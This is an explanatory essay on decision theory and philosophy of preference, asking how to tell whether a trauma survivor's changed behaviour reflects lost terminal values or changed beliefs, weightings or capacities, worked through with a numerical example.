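# How to tell a change in terminal values from a change in beliefs, priorities or capacities

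## What terminal values are, and four reasons behaviour can change after trauma

A terminal value is something a person, or any other agent, values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something an agent values because it believes that thing leads to something else of value. Most people want money for what it buys, so money is an instrumental value for them. A parent usually wants her child to be well even if nothing further comes of it, so her child's wellbeing is a terminal value for her.

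The distinction becomes hard to apply when someone's behaviour changes. A person who survives an assault, a war or a grave illness may stop seeing friends or drop a cause she gave years to. She may no longer care about them, as the people around her may conclude. She may care as much as before but believe that the world has become more dangerous. She may now give more weight to safety, which she always wanted too. Or she may want the same things but be unable to act on them. All four changes can produce the same behaviour, but only some of them alter what she values for its own sake.

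### Means and ends as different types of quantity

Ordinary language hides the difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, points out that a man will say he wants his sister to live and, with the same verb, that he wants to give her penicillin, although he wants the penicillin only as long as he expects it to cure her pneumonia. To pull the two wants apart, Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, sets up a decision system with four elements:

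- a list of possible outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies);
- a list of possible actions (give penicillin, withhold it);
- a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it (1 if she lives, 0 if she dies);
- a conditional probability function, which records how likely the agent thinks each outcome is, given each action (she lives with probability 0.9 on penicillin and 0.3 without).

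For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. Giving penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3.

Terminal values are part of the utility function. Penicillin is not in that function, and the brother values it only because he believes it raises his sister's chance of surviving. If he came to believe the reverse, that she has a 0.3 chance with penicillin and a 0.9 chance without it, he would withhold the drug as firmly as he now gives it, but the utilities of 1 and 0 would not change. For a fixed utility function, instrumental values depend strictly on beliefs about matters of fact.

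Utility belongs to outcomes, and expected utility belongs to actions. Yudkowsky treats these two numbers as different types, in the programmer's sense, and imagines a philosopher who confuses them. The philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants only her own happiness. When someone objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers that she must have valued that choice above the others. This answer confuses the outcomes she wanted with the expected utility of her action. In this system, every chosen action has the highest expected utility, whatever the agent wants, so her choice doesn't show which outcomes she values.

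It is easy to make the same mistake with a trauma survivor. If she stays at home every evening, that option presumably scores highest for her, but it does not follow that she values being at home for its own sake.

A terminal value need not override everything else. The brother would not save his sister if her recovery somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, but he still values her life for its own sake. He would refuse because the outcome as a whole also contains something worse. Instrumental values are missing from the bare four-element system because its actions lead directly to outcomes. They return once the agent plans through intermediate steps. A man who wants chocolate wants to reach the supermarket, so he wants to get into his car, and for that he wants his keys. When he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he puts the keys down,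 though his taste for chocolate hasn't changed.

### Rokeach's different usage

Much of the psychological research on values uses "terminal value" in another sense, from the social psychologist Milton Rokeach. In a 1970 conference paper, Rokeach defined a terminal value as "a desirable end state of existence" and an instrumental value as "a desirable mode of behavior". Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, gives self-respect and pleasure as examples of terminal values, and politeness and courage as examples of instrumental values. The reference article *Values Theory and Research* gives freedom, equality, peace and salvation as other examples of terminal values.

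This definition doesn't require a person to value an end-state only for its own sake. On Rokeach's list, equality is a terminal value even for someone who prizes it chiefly because he thinks it keeps the peace, and honesty is an instrumental value even for someone who is honest with no further purpose in mind. The questionnaire built on the list also doesn't record people's reasons for their values. In the version in the University of Colorado's *Rokeach Values Survey*, respondents tick the five end-states that matter most to them and rank those five, then do the same for the modes of behaviour.

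People seem to see some difference between the two lists. In *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values*, Schwartz and Bilsky (1987) had 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany rate Rokeach's 36 values as guiding principles in their lives. When the researchers mapped the ratings, end-states and modes of behaviour fell into separate regions in both countries. This supports Rokeach's distinction between kinds of goal, but it doesn't show which of the goals anyone holds for their own sake.

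Steinert explains that Rokeach thought everybody holds the same 18 terminal and 18 instrumental values and that people differ only in how they rank them. On that theory, a terminal value can fall to eighteenth place, but nobody can lose one. So when a psychologist working in this tradition reports a change in terminal values, the finding is about rank order. The stricter claim that a person has stopped valuing something for its own sake needs other evidence. From here on, "terminal value" means something a person values for its own sake.

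### Expected utility, and what the formula leaves out

Yudkowsky's system is a small version of expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose when one is unsure what an action will bring about. The formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives it, is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where A is an action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of an outcome if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. On the usual reading beliefs enter through P and values through U.

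A change in how much one outcome matters relative to another can change what a person does, even if she still ranks the outcomes in the same order. The encyclopedia entry illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. She should now leave it at home, although the forecast is the same and she still likes free hands best and getting wet least.

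Only such relative sizes are meaningful, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which action ranks highest.

The formula has no term for capacity. The philosopher John Pollock criticises the theory for this in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002). He argues that the standard calculation makes sense only for actions that an agent cannot fail to perform, and that no such actions exist. Suppose somebody offers you ten dollars to wiggle your left index finger ten minutes from now and a hundred to wiggle your right one, which is currently paralysed. The formula compares only the two payments, so it favours the right finger, however unlikely the finger is to recover in time.

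On Pollock's account, an agent may try to do something and fail, or she may be unable even to try because, when the moment comes, she has no plan or lacks the resources or knowledge the plan requires. He therefore takes the value of trying, subtracts what she would get by doing none of the alternatives in a situation where she could have tried, and multiplies the difference by the probability that she will be able to try. This makes capacity a separate factor alongside beliefs and values.

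Expected utility theory is used here only to distinguish the possible reasons for a change in behaviour, not to describe how people actually think. The theory mispredicts many real choices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, and its defenders offer it mainly as a theory of how people should decide.

### One woman, four changes

Suppose a woman met her friends every week but stopped after an assault. She values their company for its own sake, and an evening of it is worth 10 to her. Harm on the way home counts as −100, the effort of going out as −1, and staying at home as 0, the baseline. Before the assault, she estimated the risk of harm at 0.01 per evening.

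A safe evening is then worth 10 − 1 = 9, and an evening that ends in harm is worth 9 − 100 = −91. Going out scores 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × (−91) = 8. A shorter way to the same figure is

score = 10 (company) − 100 (harm) × risk − 1 (effort).

Eight is more than zero, so she goes. Each row below the first changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| What has changed | Company | Weight on harm | Believed risk | Effort | Score for going out |
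|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 8 |
| Her belief about the risk | 10 | 100 | 0.12 | 1 | −3 |
| The weight she gives to harm | 10 | 1,200 | 0.01 | 1 | −3 |
| Her capacity to act | 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 8, but panic stops her |
| The value of company itself | 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | −2 |

If her beliefs have changed, she now thinks that harm will come on twelve evenings in a hundred. She still wants the same things just as much, and would go out again if she thought the risk was under nine in a hundred. The 2025 paper *Obsessive Beliefs in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* uses the term "overestimation of threat" for a tendency to think harm is unrealistically likely. Her new estimate may be accurate, though, if the streets are that dangerous and she used to be naive.

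With the changed weighting, she estimates the risk as she did before but minds harm twelve times as much. Anything above 900 would keep her in. She still values both company and safety, but she would now give up more company for the same amount of safety. Whether a new weighting counts as a new value is a separate question.

Panic is different because going out still has a positive expected value, but she puts on her coat and cannot get through the door. Pollock's examples are bus strikes and paralysed fingers, but his correction also fits her case. If she can bring herself to try on one evening in ten, and succeeds whenever she tries, going out scores 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. That is still above zero, so she is right to keep planning to go, even though she spends nine evenings out of ten at home. Capacity and belief are harder to separate if she often sets out, fails at the door and wastes the effort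 each time. With a chance q of getting through, an attempt is worth 9q − 1, which is negative once q drops below one in nine. If she knows her odds, she will then stop trying, because her lost capacity has changed what she believes about her chances.

In the last row, the value of company has fallen to 0, though any value below 2 would have had the same effect. This is the only one of the four cases in which she has stopped valuing something for its own sake, assuming company was a terminal value before. If she wanted company only because it cheered her up, and it no longer does, then she has lost a derived preference, and her fundamental preference, to be cheerful, may be intact.

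The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* sorts changes of preference similarly. In some models new beliefs change the agent's preferences, and in others the agent's basic evaluations change. The woman's new belief fits the first kind, while her new weighting and her indifference to company fit the second. Panic fits neither, because preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, and panic has stopped her choices from following her preferences.

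Real cases can involve several of these changes at once. White, McManus and Ehlers (2008), in *An investigation of whether patients with post-traumatic stress disorder overestimate the probability*, questioned 43 people who had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting condition of intrusive memories, avoidance and alarm, after serious accidents, torture or assault. On scales from 0 to 100, these patients rated the likelihood of a future trauma at 33 on average and its badness at 79, while people who were not patients gave average ratings of 17 and 68. The patients' ratings were therefore higher for both factors in "harm × risk". The badness ratings don't isolate how heavily patients weigh harm, because patients rated how "bad or distressing" the event would be, and their answers may include a prediction about how well they would cope.

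### What depends on the answer

The four versions need different treatment. Evidence about the actual risk gives some help to the woman who believes the risk is 0.12, but little to the one who panics at the door. In a study by White and colleagues, patients rated future traumas as both less likely and less bad after cognitive therapy, a talking treatment that works on a patient's interpretations. Their symptoms fell more where their badness ratings fell more, even after the researchers allowed for changes in the likelihood ratings. The link between symptoms and likelihood ratings disappeared once the researchers allowed for badness. The study had about three dozen patients and no untreated PTSD group for comparison, so it is only weak evidence about where therapists might concentrate.

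How to respect her wishes depends on the same point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, for followers of David Hume, a preference can be criticised as irrational only if it is inconsistent or rests on a false belief. By that standard, friends who correct her mistaken estimate of the risk are helping her get what she wants. But if she no longer values company, friends who coax her out are pressing their wishes against hers. Other philosophers allow more grounds for criticism, for instance that a person would prefer not to have the preference, and a woman who minds harm at 1,200 might well wish she minded it less.

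Suppose her friends offer to come to her house, where she feels safe and doesn't have to go out the door. If company is still worth 10 to her, she has good reason to say yes, whether a belief, a weighting or panic has been keeping her in, but she has no reason to if it is now worth 0.

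## What makes a change in terminal values genuine

The woman who stopped seeing her friends came to put a value of 0 on company. She lost a terminal value only if she used to want company for its own sake. Decision theorists make the same distinction between "fundamental preferences" and "derived preferences". A preference is a comparison, such as between an evening with friends and an evening alone, and the two terms distinguish preferences by where they come from.

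In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the difference between derived and fundamental preferences with two lottery tickets. A man can have either ticket and doesn't mind which, until he learns that the left-hand one has won this week's draw and wants that one. His new preference is derived, because it follows from the news and the preference he already had for a winning ticket over a losing one. A preference is fundamental if no other preference of the same person grounds or justifies it.

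"Grounds" and "justifies" are separate conditions. One preference grounds another if it determines the other without causing it. Given what the man believes, his wish for the left-hand ticket consists in his wish to win. One preference justifies another if, by the standards of decision theory, it gives the person a reason to hold the other. Strohmaier and Messerli assume that the two relations coincide in a well-functioning mind, and they call this assumption optimistic. Someone's preference for David Bowie over the Bee Gees might ground her preference for studying mathematics over sociology without justifying it, because nothing she believes connects music with degrees. They would call that a local breakdown of rational agency.

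People find their fundamental preferences by asking themselves "why?" until they can answer only that they like one thing more than another. They can end in different places even when they value the same things. One believer wants to obey God because she wants to do good and thinks that God commands it, while another wants to do good because she wants to obey God. Both have the same two preferences, but each derives the one that the other holds as fundamental. So knowing that a person values something, such as company, freedom or obedience, is not enough to tell whether she values it for its own sake.

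A preference change is fundamental if and only if the person gains, loses or changes at least one fundamental preference. Derived preferences usually change too. If the man with the tickets stopped caring about money, he would no longer want the left-hand ticket, even though he had learned nothing new.

The definition treats preferences as states of mind that cause choices. Many economists treat them as shorthand for patterns of behaviour. On their view, if a woman used to go out and now stays in, that alone means her preference has changed, which leaves little room to ask whether the change is genuine. Strohmaier and Messerli object that this view also makes her preference useless as an explanation, since "she stays in because she prefers to" would only repeat that she stays in.

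### The letter

Strohmaier and Messerli's main example is a person who has always been outgoing and keen on social events. He learns from a letter that someone he loves has died, and he loses his taste for company. Because the change began when he learned something, it may look like the change of mind about the lottery tickets.

The news about the ticket gave a man who wanted to win a reason to prefer that ticket. The news of the death gives the bereaved man no reason to prefer an evening alone to a party, because nothing else he wants makes the death count in favour of staying in. Although the letter gave him information, reading it caused his preference for company to change without giving him a reason to change it, much as a head injury might have done.

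Small additions to the story would make the change derived. He might have gone to parties mainly to be with the person who has died. He might think it disloyal to enjoy himself so soon, or expect his friends to ask questions he couldn't bear. In each case he could explain what the death has to do with the party by mentioning something he already cared about. Strohmaier and Messerli's example excludes all such explanations.

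A change that starts with a piece of information is derived only if the content of that information bears on something the person already wants. A trauma survivor has nearly always learned something, if only that such things can happen to her, but that doesn't show that only her beliefs have changed.

In real cases, unlike in a philosopher's example, we can't rule out the other explanations by stipulation. A bereaved man who comes to dislike parties may invent a reason afterwards, or have one that he can't put into words. Suppose a second letter tells him that the first was a mistake and his friend is alive. If he disliked parties because he believed his friend was dead, the dislike should disappear once he accepts the correction, but if the shock changed his tastes, it may remain. If the dislike disappeared quickly, that would be harder to interpret, because joy at the news can also change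 his tastes directly.

### The case for tastes that never change

Some economists deny that fundamental preferences change at all. The best-known statement is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), by George Stigler and Gary Becker. Gene Callahan, writing in Mises Daily, quotes their claim that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". In Strohmaier and Messerli's account, their argument comes to this:

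1. What people ultimately want is a set of underlying commodities, such as euphoria or social distinction, and they use the goods they buy to produce these.
2. Everybody has the same tastes for the underlying commodities, and these tastes stay the same.
3. The cost of producing a commodity depends on prices, on a person's skills and past consumption, and on what she knows, and all of these can change.
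4. Changes of this kind are enough to explain even the behaviour that looks most like a change of taste, such as addiction and fashion.
5. No other approach explains as much, so economists should not assume changes of taste.

The second step is a working assumption, and its support comes from the fourth and fifth.

To explain heroin addiction, Stigler and Becker suppose that users want euphoria and produce it with heroin. Each episode of euphoria depletes a stock of "euphoria capital", so the same euphoria later takes more heroin. They also suppose that users want nearly as much euphoria even when it takes more heroin. If one dose used to give a user ten units of euphoria and now gives five, he needs two doses for the same effect. His consumption doubles, but his taste for euphoria hasn't changed.

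Fashion seems harder for them to explain, because a jacket with shoulder pads looks the same now as it did in the 1980s, and people who no longer like it don't seem to have learned anything about it. Stigler and Becker reply that the wearers wanted social distinction, which requires clothes that are new in a way others will come to approve of. Predicting what others will approve of takes skill and effort. Shoulder pads once brought distinction but no longer do, so people who want distinction as much as ever have stopped wearing them.

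The same approach would fit the bereaved man. An economist could say that he always wanted cheerfulness and used parties to produce it. On this account, cheerfulness matters to him as much as before, but he has given up parties because grief has made them a poor way to produce it. This is a serious alternative to the claim that he has lost a terminal value, and it may well be true of some bereaved people.

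### Replies to Stigler and Becker

A model that assumes stable tastes may fit a person's behaviour without describing what happened in her mind. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that many incompatible models will fit the same behaviour, so the choice between them has to rest on something other than fit. They consider two grounds for it.

What we know about causes gives one reason to think that fundamental preferences change. Heroin interferes with the nervous system, and if preferences are states of that system, it would be surprising if heavy use left every fundamental preference intact. Strohmaier and Messerli extend this argument to brain damage and sleep deprivation, and to healthy processes such as growing up and pregnancy. The argument makes fundamental change likely in general but is weaker evidence about any single case. Beliefs and capacities also depend on the nervous system, so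 evidence that an event altered someone's brain doesn't show whether it altered their preferences, beliefs or capacities.

Stigler and Becker also defend stable tastes on grounds of simplicity. They claim that no rival approach is as general as theirs, but a model in which tastes can change is usually more general, since stable tastes are the special case in which the change is zero. Their better argument is that stable tastes explain everything that needs explaining, so economists don't have to invent a change of taste whenever behaviour puzzles them. The philosopher and decision theorist Richard Bradley examines this view in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), and one of his three models allows fundamental desires to change along with beliefs. In a passage quoted by Strohmaier and Messerli, he replies that the suppositions needed to keep tastes fixed "may well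 be as ad hoc as the assumptions about taste changes" they replace. The heroin model, for example, needs a particular shape of demand and a stock of euphoria capital, which nobody has measured.

Callahan objects more bluntly that Stigler and Becker have defined changes of taste out of existence. They redescribe any apparent change of taste as a change in "consumption capital", the stock of skill and past experience that a person brings to consuming something. If a theorist may always name a more abstract good that stayed fixed, such as pleasure or comfort, no behaviour could count against the theory. For example, the theorist could say that a bereaved man was seeking pleasure all along, whether he gave up parties or threw himself into them.

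Dietrich and List (2010) give a more technical reply in *Where do preferences come from?*, describing a general method for explaining away changes of preference. The theorist divides the options more finely, supposes that the person has always had fixed preferences over these finer options, and treats the apparent change as a response to new information about which of them is on offer.

In the letter case, "going to a party" becomes two options, going while the people he loves are alive and going while in mourning. On this account the man always ranked the first above an evening alone and the second below it. He only learned from the letter which of the two options he had.

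Dietrich and List accept that some changes may be like this, but they raise three formal objections to treating all of them so:

- The man must have given some probability to every relevant outcome beforehand, because the standard rule for learning from evidence, Bayes's rule, cannot raise a probability from zero. He could not have been unaware of any of them, and people do meet situations that they had never imagined.
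- A person who only gains information never needs to guard against his own future preferences. Yet a man fighting an alcohol addiction may refuse to enter a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he will prefer to drink.
- Learning by Bayes's rule rules possibilities out and does not bring them back, so many changes of preference should be permanent. People who switch back and forth as their surroundings change would need an enormous stock of ever finer options.

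The third objection is weaker when new evidence keeps arriving, because good and bad news can move a person's estimates up and down. It is strongest when someone's preferences switch back even though they learned nothing in between.

Dietrich and List also think the recipe is psychologically implausible, because it keeps tastes simple by assuming that people have preferences over a vast number of finely described outcomes. The disagreement about the bereaved man therefore depends on whether, before the letter came, he ranked going to a party while in mourning below spending the evening alone. The letter revealed an old preference if he did, but gave him a new one if he had never formed a view.

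These objections do not refute every theory of stable preferences. Dietrich and List find another version more promising, in which a person's perception of the options varies with the context but his ranking of the options as he perceives them stays fixed. They prefer to say that preferences change, but consider which description of the mind is right a question for psychology.

### Whether any preference is fundamental

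The definition would have no use if people had no fundamental preferences, and Bradley suggests that they may have none. He is arguing against a stricter notion from the economist Ken Binmore, who holds that preferences, beliefs and judgements of what is feasible should all be independent of one another. Binmore calls a preference intrinsic if nothing the person could learn would change it.

Bradley doubts that anyone has such preferences. People want to be wealthy, attractive and healthy, but not if this would make others envious enough to try to kill them. He says that even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs.

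Strohmaier and Messerli can grant this, because they allow fundamental preferences to change in response to information. The bereaved man lost his taste for company because of a letter, but the taste had been fundamental, since he didn't derive it from anything else he wanted.

Bradley's example of the envied man doesn't show that the man values health only as a means, either. He may value health for itself but care more about not being murdered, just as the brother may value his sister for herself but not save her at the cost of the Earth.

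On a stronger reading, Bradley claims that every preference rests on other preferences and beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli answer with a regress argument. If every preference rested on another, the chain of preferences would either go on for ever or return to its starting point. It can't go on for ever, because a finite mind can't store infinitely many preferences. It can't form a circle either, because someone who prefers a career in philosophy to one in finance because she prefers thought to money can't then explain her preference for thought by her preference for philosophy. So some preference must rest on no other.

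The first half of the argument works only for preferences that the mind stores one by one. A finite mind can have an unlimited number of preferences if it generates them from a rule, such as preferring any larger sum of money to any smaller one. Anyone who thinks attitudes can support one another in a web will reject the second half, and Strohmaier and Messerli note that the philosopher Gilbert Harman takes a different view of circular justification.

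Their other argument is that people often have tastes for which they can give a cause but no reason. A woman may prefer the smell of old books to that of Chanel No. 5 because she spent happy hours as a child with a second-hand copy of *Pippi Longstocking*. The memory explains how she came to like the smell, but she doesn't like it for the sake of anything else.

Even if the regress argument succeeds, it shows only that a person has at least one fundamental preference. Stigler and Becker could agree and add that this preference is for something like pleasure and never changes. If the argument fails and attitudes form a web with no bottom layer, a version of the original distinction remains, between changes that begin with a belief and changes that begin with a desire. Bradley studies changes that begin with a desire, and Strohmaier and Messerli think most of what they say about fundamental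 change would also apply to these changes.

Bradley also offers a formal substitute for fundamental preferences. It starts from possible worlds, each of which is a complete way that everything could be. A person's degrees of desire for whole worlds are the fundamental ones, and her desires for anything less specific follow from them together with her probabilities. If v(w) is how desirable she finds world w before a change and v\*(w) how desirable she finds it afterwards, then to deny fundamental change is to assert that, for every pair of worlds,

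v\*(w) ≥ v\*(w′) if and only if v(w) ≥ v(w′).

Strohmaier and Messerli think that no human mind can hold preferences over complete worlds, so they place fundamental preferences at a coarser level, such as company over solitude. But suppose a man with that preference has to choose among more specific options, such as dinner with one old friend, a wedding full of strangers, or a walk alone in the rain. If his ranking of company and solitude changes merely because somebody described the options in more detail, it hardly seems fundamental. If it stays the same, he may seem to have derived it from his rankings of the specific options all along.

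They reply that a finer description can change what people fundamentally prefer, as many other causes can. To address whether it should, they draw on Bradley, who holds that finding one's categories too coarse is no reason to change one's attitude to the coarse options. Even if the man's ranking stays the same, it doesn't follow that the finer preferences came first, because he may have formed them only when someone asked.

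### Two taxonomies of change

Lang and van der Torre (2007), in *From belief change to preference change*, sort preference changes by what precedes them. Preferences may change after the agent learns a new fact, after the world changes, after the agent itself changes, or "per se". A man might stop going to a café because he hears that the kitchen is dirty, because winter has made the terrace cold, because he has grown older and noise tires him, or just because he no longer likes the place. Lang and van der Torre consider learning a new fact the most natural of the four and develop it in the most detail.

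Trauma is hard to classify in this scheme because one event can belong under several headings. The death reported in the letter is a change in the world, the letter gives the man a new fact, and grief changes the man himself. The headings also don't show whether a change is fundamental. For example, the older man may like the café as much as ever but be too tired to go.

A second taxonomy, from writing on AI alignment, sorts changes by what happens to the person's values. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same subject, as when a soldier who prized obedience comes to prize independent judgement. In development, a person adds a value and keeps the others, as when someone who prizes courage comes to prize compassion too. In refinement, a value becomes more detailed. A woman who thought honesty meant not lying may come to think it also forbids misleading people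 with true statements.

It can be hard to tell whether refining a value changes a person's terminal values. If the woman valued honesty because she didn't want to deceive anyone, and has now noticed that true statements can deceive, her new rule follows from a value she already held. If she had never taken a position on true but misleading statements and could as easily have decided to allow them, she has formed a new preference, which may be fundamental.

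The scheme also lacks a category for the loss of a value. The bereaved man has stopped caring about company without replacing that value, adding a new one or making an old one more precise. This is the change that people most often suspect after a trauma, and Strohmaier and Messerli's definition explicitly includes it.

In the second taxonomy, a change is genuine only if it shows in how the person reasons and acts, and only if her values could have developed differently. The second condition excludes values that merely unfold, as a child's latent leanings might if they could lead to only one adult outlook. Read strictly, it can also exclude changes caused by trauma. Suppose an injury to a certain part of the brain always destroyed a person's taste for company. No other outcome would be possible after the injury, so the change would not count as genuine. It makes more sense to count the change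 as genuine if the person would have kept the value without the injury.

Forced behaviour doesn't count as a change of values. A man who denounces his neighbour at gunpoint acts against his values but still holds them. He prefers denouncing the neighbour to refusing because he wants to live and believes the gunman will shoot, so the preference should disappear once he believes the threat has gone. People who live for years with a violent partner or under an occupying army may act under threat for so long that others mistake the behaviour for their character.

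### When a preference is both fundamental and derived

Some preferences are both terminal and instrumental. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a citizen who prefers democracy to authoritarian rule for its own sake and also because he believes democracies are better at fighting corruption.

Strohmaier and Messerli see two ways to describe him. He may have a single preference, which his views on corruption justify but which would survive without them. Or he may have two preferences with the same content, one fundamental and one derived. The answer depends on whether one counts preferences by their content or by their origin, and they regard this as partly a question for psychology. On either description, he has a fundamental preference that he could lose.

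Because the citizen values democracy both for its own sake and for its effect on corruption, it is hard to notice if he stops valuing it for its own sake. Suppose the first reason is worth 6 to him and the second 4, that these values add up, and that the effort of campaigning for democracy counts 3 against it. If he learns that democracies are as corrupt as other governments, he has lost no terminal value, and campaigning still has a net value of 6 − 3 = 3, so he carries on. If instead a war leaves him indifferent to democracy as such but not to corruption, he has lost a terminal value, but campaigning still has a net value of 4 − 3 = 1, so he carries on.

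## Changed beliefs about the world

After the assault, the woman who used to meet her friends every week may expect harm on twelve evenings in a hundred, where she once expected it on one. Anyone who claims that only her beliefs have changed has to say what stayed the same. Richard Bradley specifies this exactly in his models of preference revision.

### Three models of revision

The three models in *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* differ in what they hold fixed. Classical conditioning explains every change of preference by new information and holds the person's prior beliefs and fundamental desires fixed. Jeffrey conditioning also lets her prior beliefs change. Generalised conditioning lets her fundamental desires change too, so it is the only one that departs from the fixed tastes Stigler and Becker insisted on in *De Gustibus*.

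Classical conditioning has nothing to do with Pavlov's dogs. It is the textbook rule for learning something for certain. If p stands for a person's old degrees of belief and q for her new ones, then after learning A she should believe any other claim X as strongly as she used to believe it on the supposition that A was true:

q(X) = p(X | A)

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, extends the rule to desires. A guest may prefer to bring white wine to dinner if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. Once he learns that they are serving fish, he should adopt the preference he already had for that case, which is for white. Similarly, if news of a sunny day is worth 3 to someone and news of a sunny day with a picnic is worth 8, then a picnic is worth the difference, 5, once they know the day will be sunny.

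People often become more confident of something without becoming certain. For these cases the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule that lists the possibilities A₁, A₂ and so on, lets the person's confidence in each of them move, and works out the rest:

q(X) = Σ p(X | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

Suppose the woman thinks her risk of harm is 0.2 per evening if a violent gang works the area and practically zero if not. She used to think the probability that a gang worked there was 0.05, so she estimated her overall risk at 0.01. A rumour raises that probability to 0.6, and her estimate rises to 0.12. She still doesn't know whether there is a gang, and her view of how dangerous one would be hasn't changed.

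Generalised conditioning adds a term for desires that move by themselves. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, shows what is left of the rule when beliefs stay put and only desires change:

new v(X) = old v(X) + Σ (change in v(Aᵢ)) × p(Aᵢ | X)

Here v(X) is how desirable the person finds X. If an evening with friends is worth 10 less to the woman than before, then a choir rehearsal at which she has an even chance of meeting them is worth 5 less. A trip to the cinema alone is worth the same as before. If instead she has come to think the streets are dangerous, the cinema trip also loses value, but a phone call to a friend does not. So the two changes affect different activities, and someone who checks only whether she still goes out on Thursdays will miss this.

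Generalised conditioning is too flexible to detect changed desires reliably. Grüne-Yanoff points out that the rule can reproduce any change, given a suitable list of possibilities, so a good fit is no evidence that desires changed. He also gives an example in which a single reversal of preference reveals little. A diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, then tries two of the menus again and comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. He may now like Chinese food more, Afghan food less, or both, and we can't tell which from the model.

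All three models describe only the rational effects of an experience. In Bradley's example, someone learns that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. Her attitudes will probably change in ways that don't follow from that fact alone. The same is true of a woman who learns about street violence by suffering it. Her case resembles that of the man whose letter changed his taste for company without giving him a reason.

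### What stays fixed when only beliefs change

Bradley's guiding principle is that a change in how likely possibilities are should not affect how desirable they are relative to one another. For example, he would much rather teach advanced decision theory than introductory logic. A hint about which course the head of department means to give him should not change how strongly he prefers decision theory.

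The reasoning behind the principle is short:

1. How desirable an unspecific prospect is, such as "an evening out", is an average over the ways it could turn out, weighted by how likely each of them is.
2. New beliefs change the weights, so they can change the average.
3. A fully described outcome leaves open nothing that the person cares about. It can turn out in only one way, so there are no weights to change.
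4. New beliefs alone therefore cannot move one fully described outcome relative to another.

They can move all of them together. Bradley measures desirability by how good it would be to learn that something is true, compared with what the person expected anyway, so the zero point depends on her expectations. The new value of each outcome is its old value minus a constant:

w(Aᵢ) = v(Aᵢ) − k

He describes k as the amount by which experience has shown the world to be better or worse than the person had believed.

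For the woman, a safe evening out was worth 9, an evening that ended in harm −91 and an evening at home 0. Suppose that on any given day she thought it equally likely that she would go out or stay in. Her average expectation was then 4 before the assault, when going out scored 8, and is −1.5 now that going out scores −3. Measured from those expectations, the values are:

| Prospect | Before | After |
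|---|---|---|
| Safe evening out | 5 | 10.5 |
| Evening out that ends in harm | −95 | −89.5 |
| Evening at home | −4 | 1.5 |
| Going out, outcome unknown | 4 | −1.5 |

The constant k is −5.5, so every fully described outcome has gone up by 5.5. An evening at home used to be a mild disappointment and is now a mild relief. A friend who noticed this might conclude that she has come to value being at home, but a safe evening out still beats an evening at home by 9 and still beats an evening that ends in harm by 100. Only the unspecific prospect of going out has changed places with staying in. (She will presumably also expect to go out less often from now on. That would alter k, but none of the gaps.)

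The other changes would affect these gaps differently. If she minded harm twelve times as much, the gap between a safe evening and a harmful one would be 1,200. If she no longer valued company, a safe evening out would be worth 1 less than an evening at home. If panic were keeping her at home, all the gaps would be the same as before the assault, so this criterion can't distinguish a changed belief from a lost capacity.

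It also assumes that she had already thought of the possibility of assault. If she hadn't, the assault made her aware of a new possibility as well as shifting her probabilities. Strohmaier and Messerli report that generalised conditioning does not cover people who become aware of something new, and that Bradley handles these cases separately. Such people should keep their old attitudes on the supposition that one of the old possibilities comes true. By that rule, the woman's values are intact if she still ranks her evenings as she always did, supposing that no assault happens.

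### The beliefs that trauma may change

The American psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman thought that trauma damages much broader beliefs than an estimate of the risk on one street. In *Shattered Assumptions* (1992), she proposed that most people hold three assumptions they rarely examine: that the world is benevolent, so good things are more common than bad and people are mostly kind; that it is meaningful, so what happens to people depends partly on what they deserve or do; and that they themselves are worthy. On her account, people know that terrible things happen, but they don't feel that such things will happen to them until one does.

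A change in beliefs as broad as these could alter much of a person's behaviour without altering their terminal values. A man who stops believing that effort is rewarded may give up campaigning for a fairer town although he wants fairness as much as ever. The assumption that one is worthy is harder to classify, because a person's worth is not an event with a probability.

Researchers most often measure beliefs after trauma with the Posttraumatic Cognitions Inventory, which Edna Foa, Anke Ehlers and colleagues published in 1999. It asks people how much they agree with 33 statements, grouped into negative beliefs about oneself, negative beliefs about the world, and self-blame. Their study included 601 people, 392 of whom had experienced a traumatic event, of whom 170 had PTSD of at least moderate severity. Those with PTSD scored far higher than the other survivors, who scored close to people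 who had not experienced trauma. This is evidence against the idea that a traumatic event by itself shatters people's assumptions.

A high score is also an imperfect measure of belief about the world, because the total includes answers about other things. "The world is a dangerous place" is such a belief, but people who agree that they feel dead inside are reporting a lost capacity for feeling, or possibly that they no longer care about anything.

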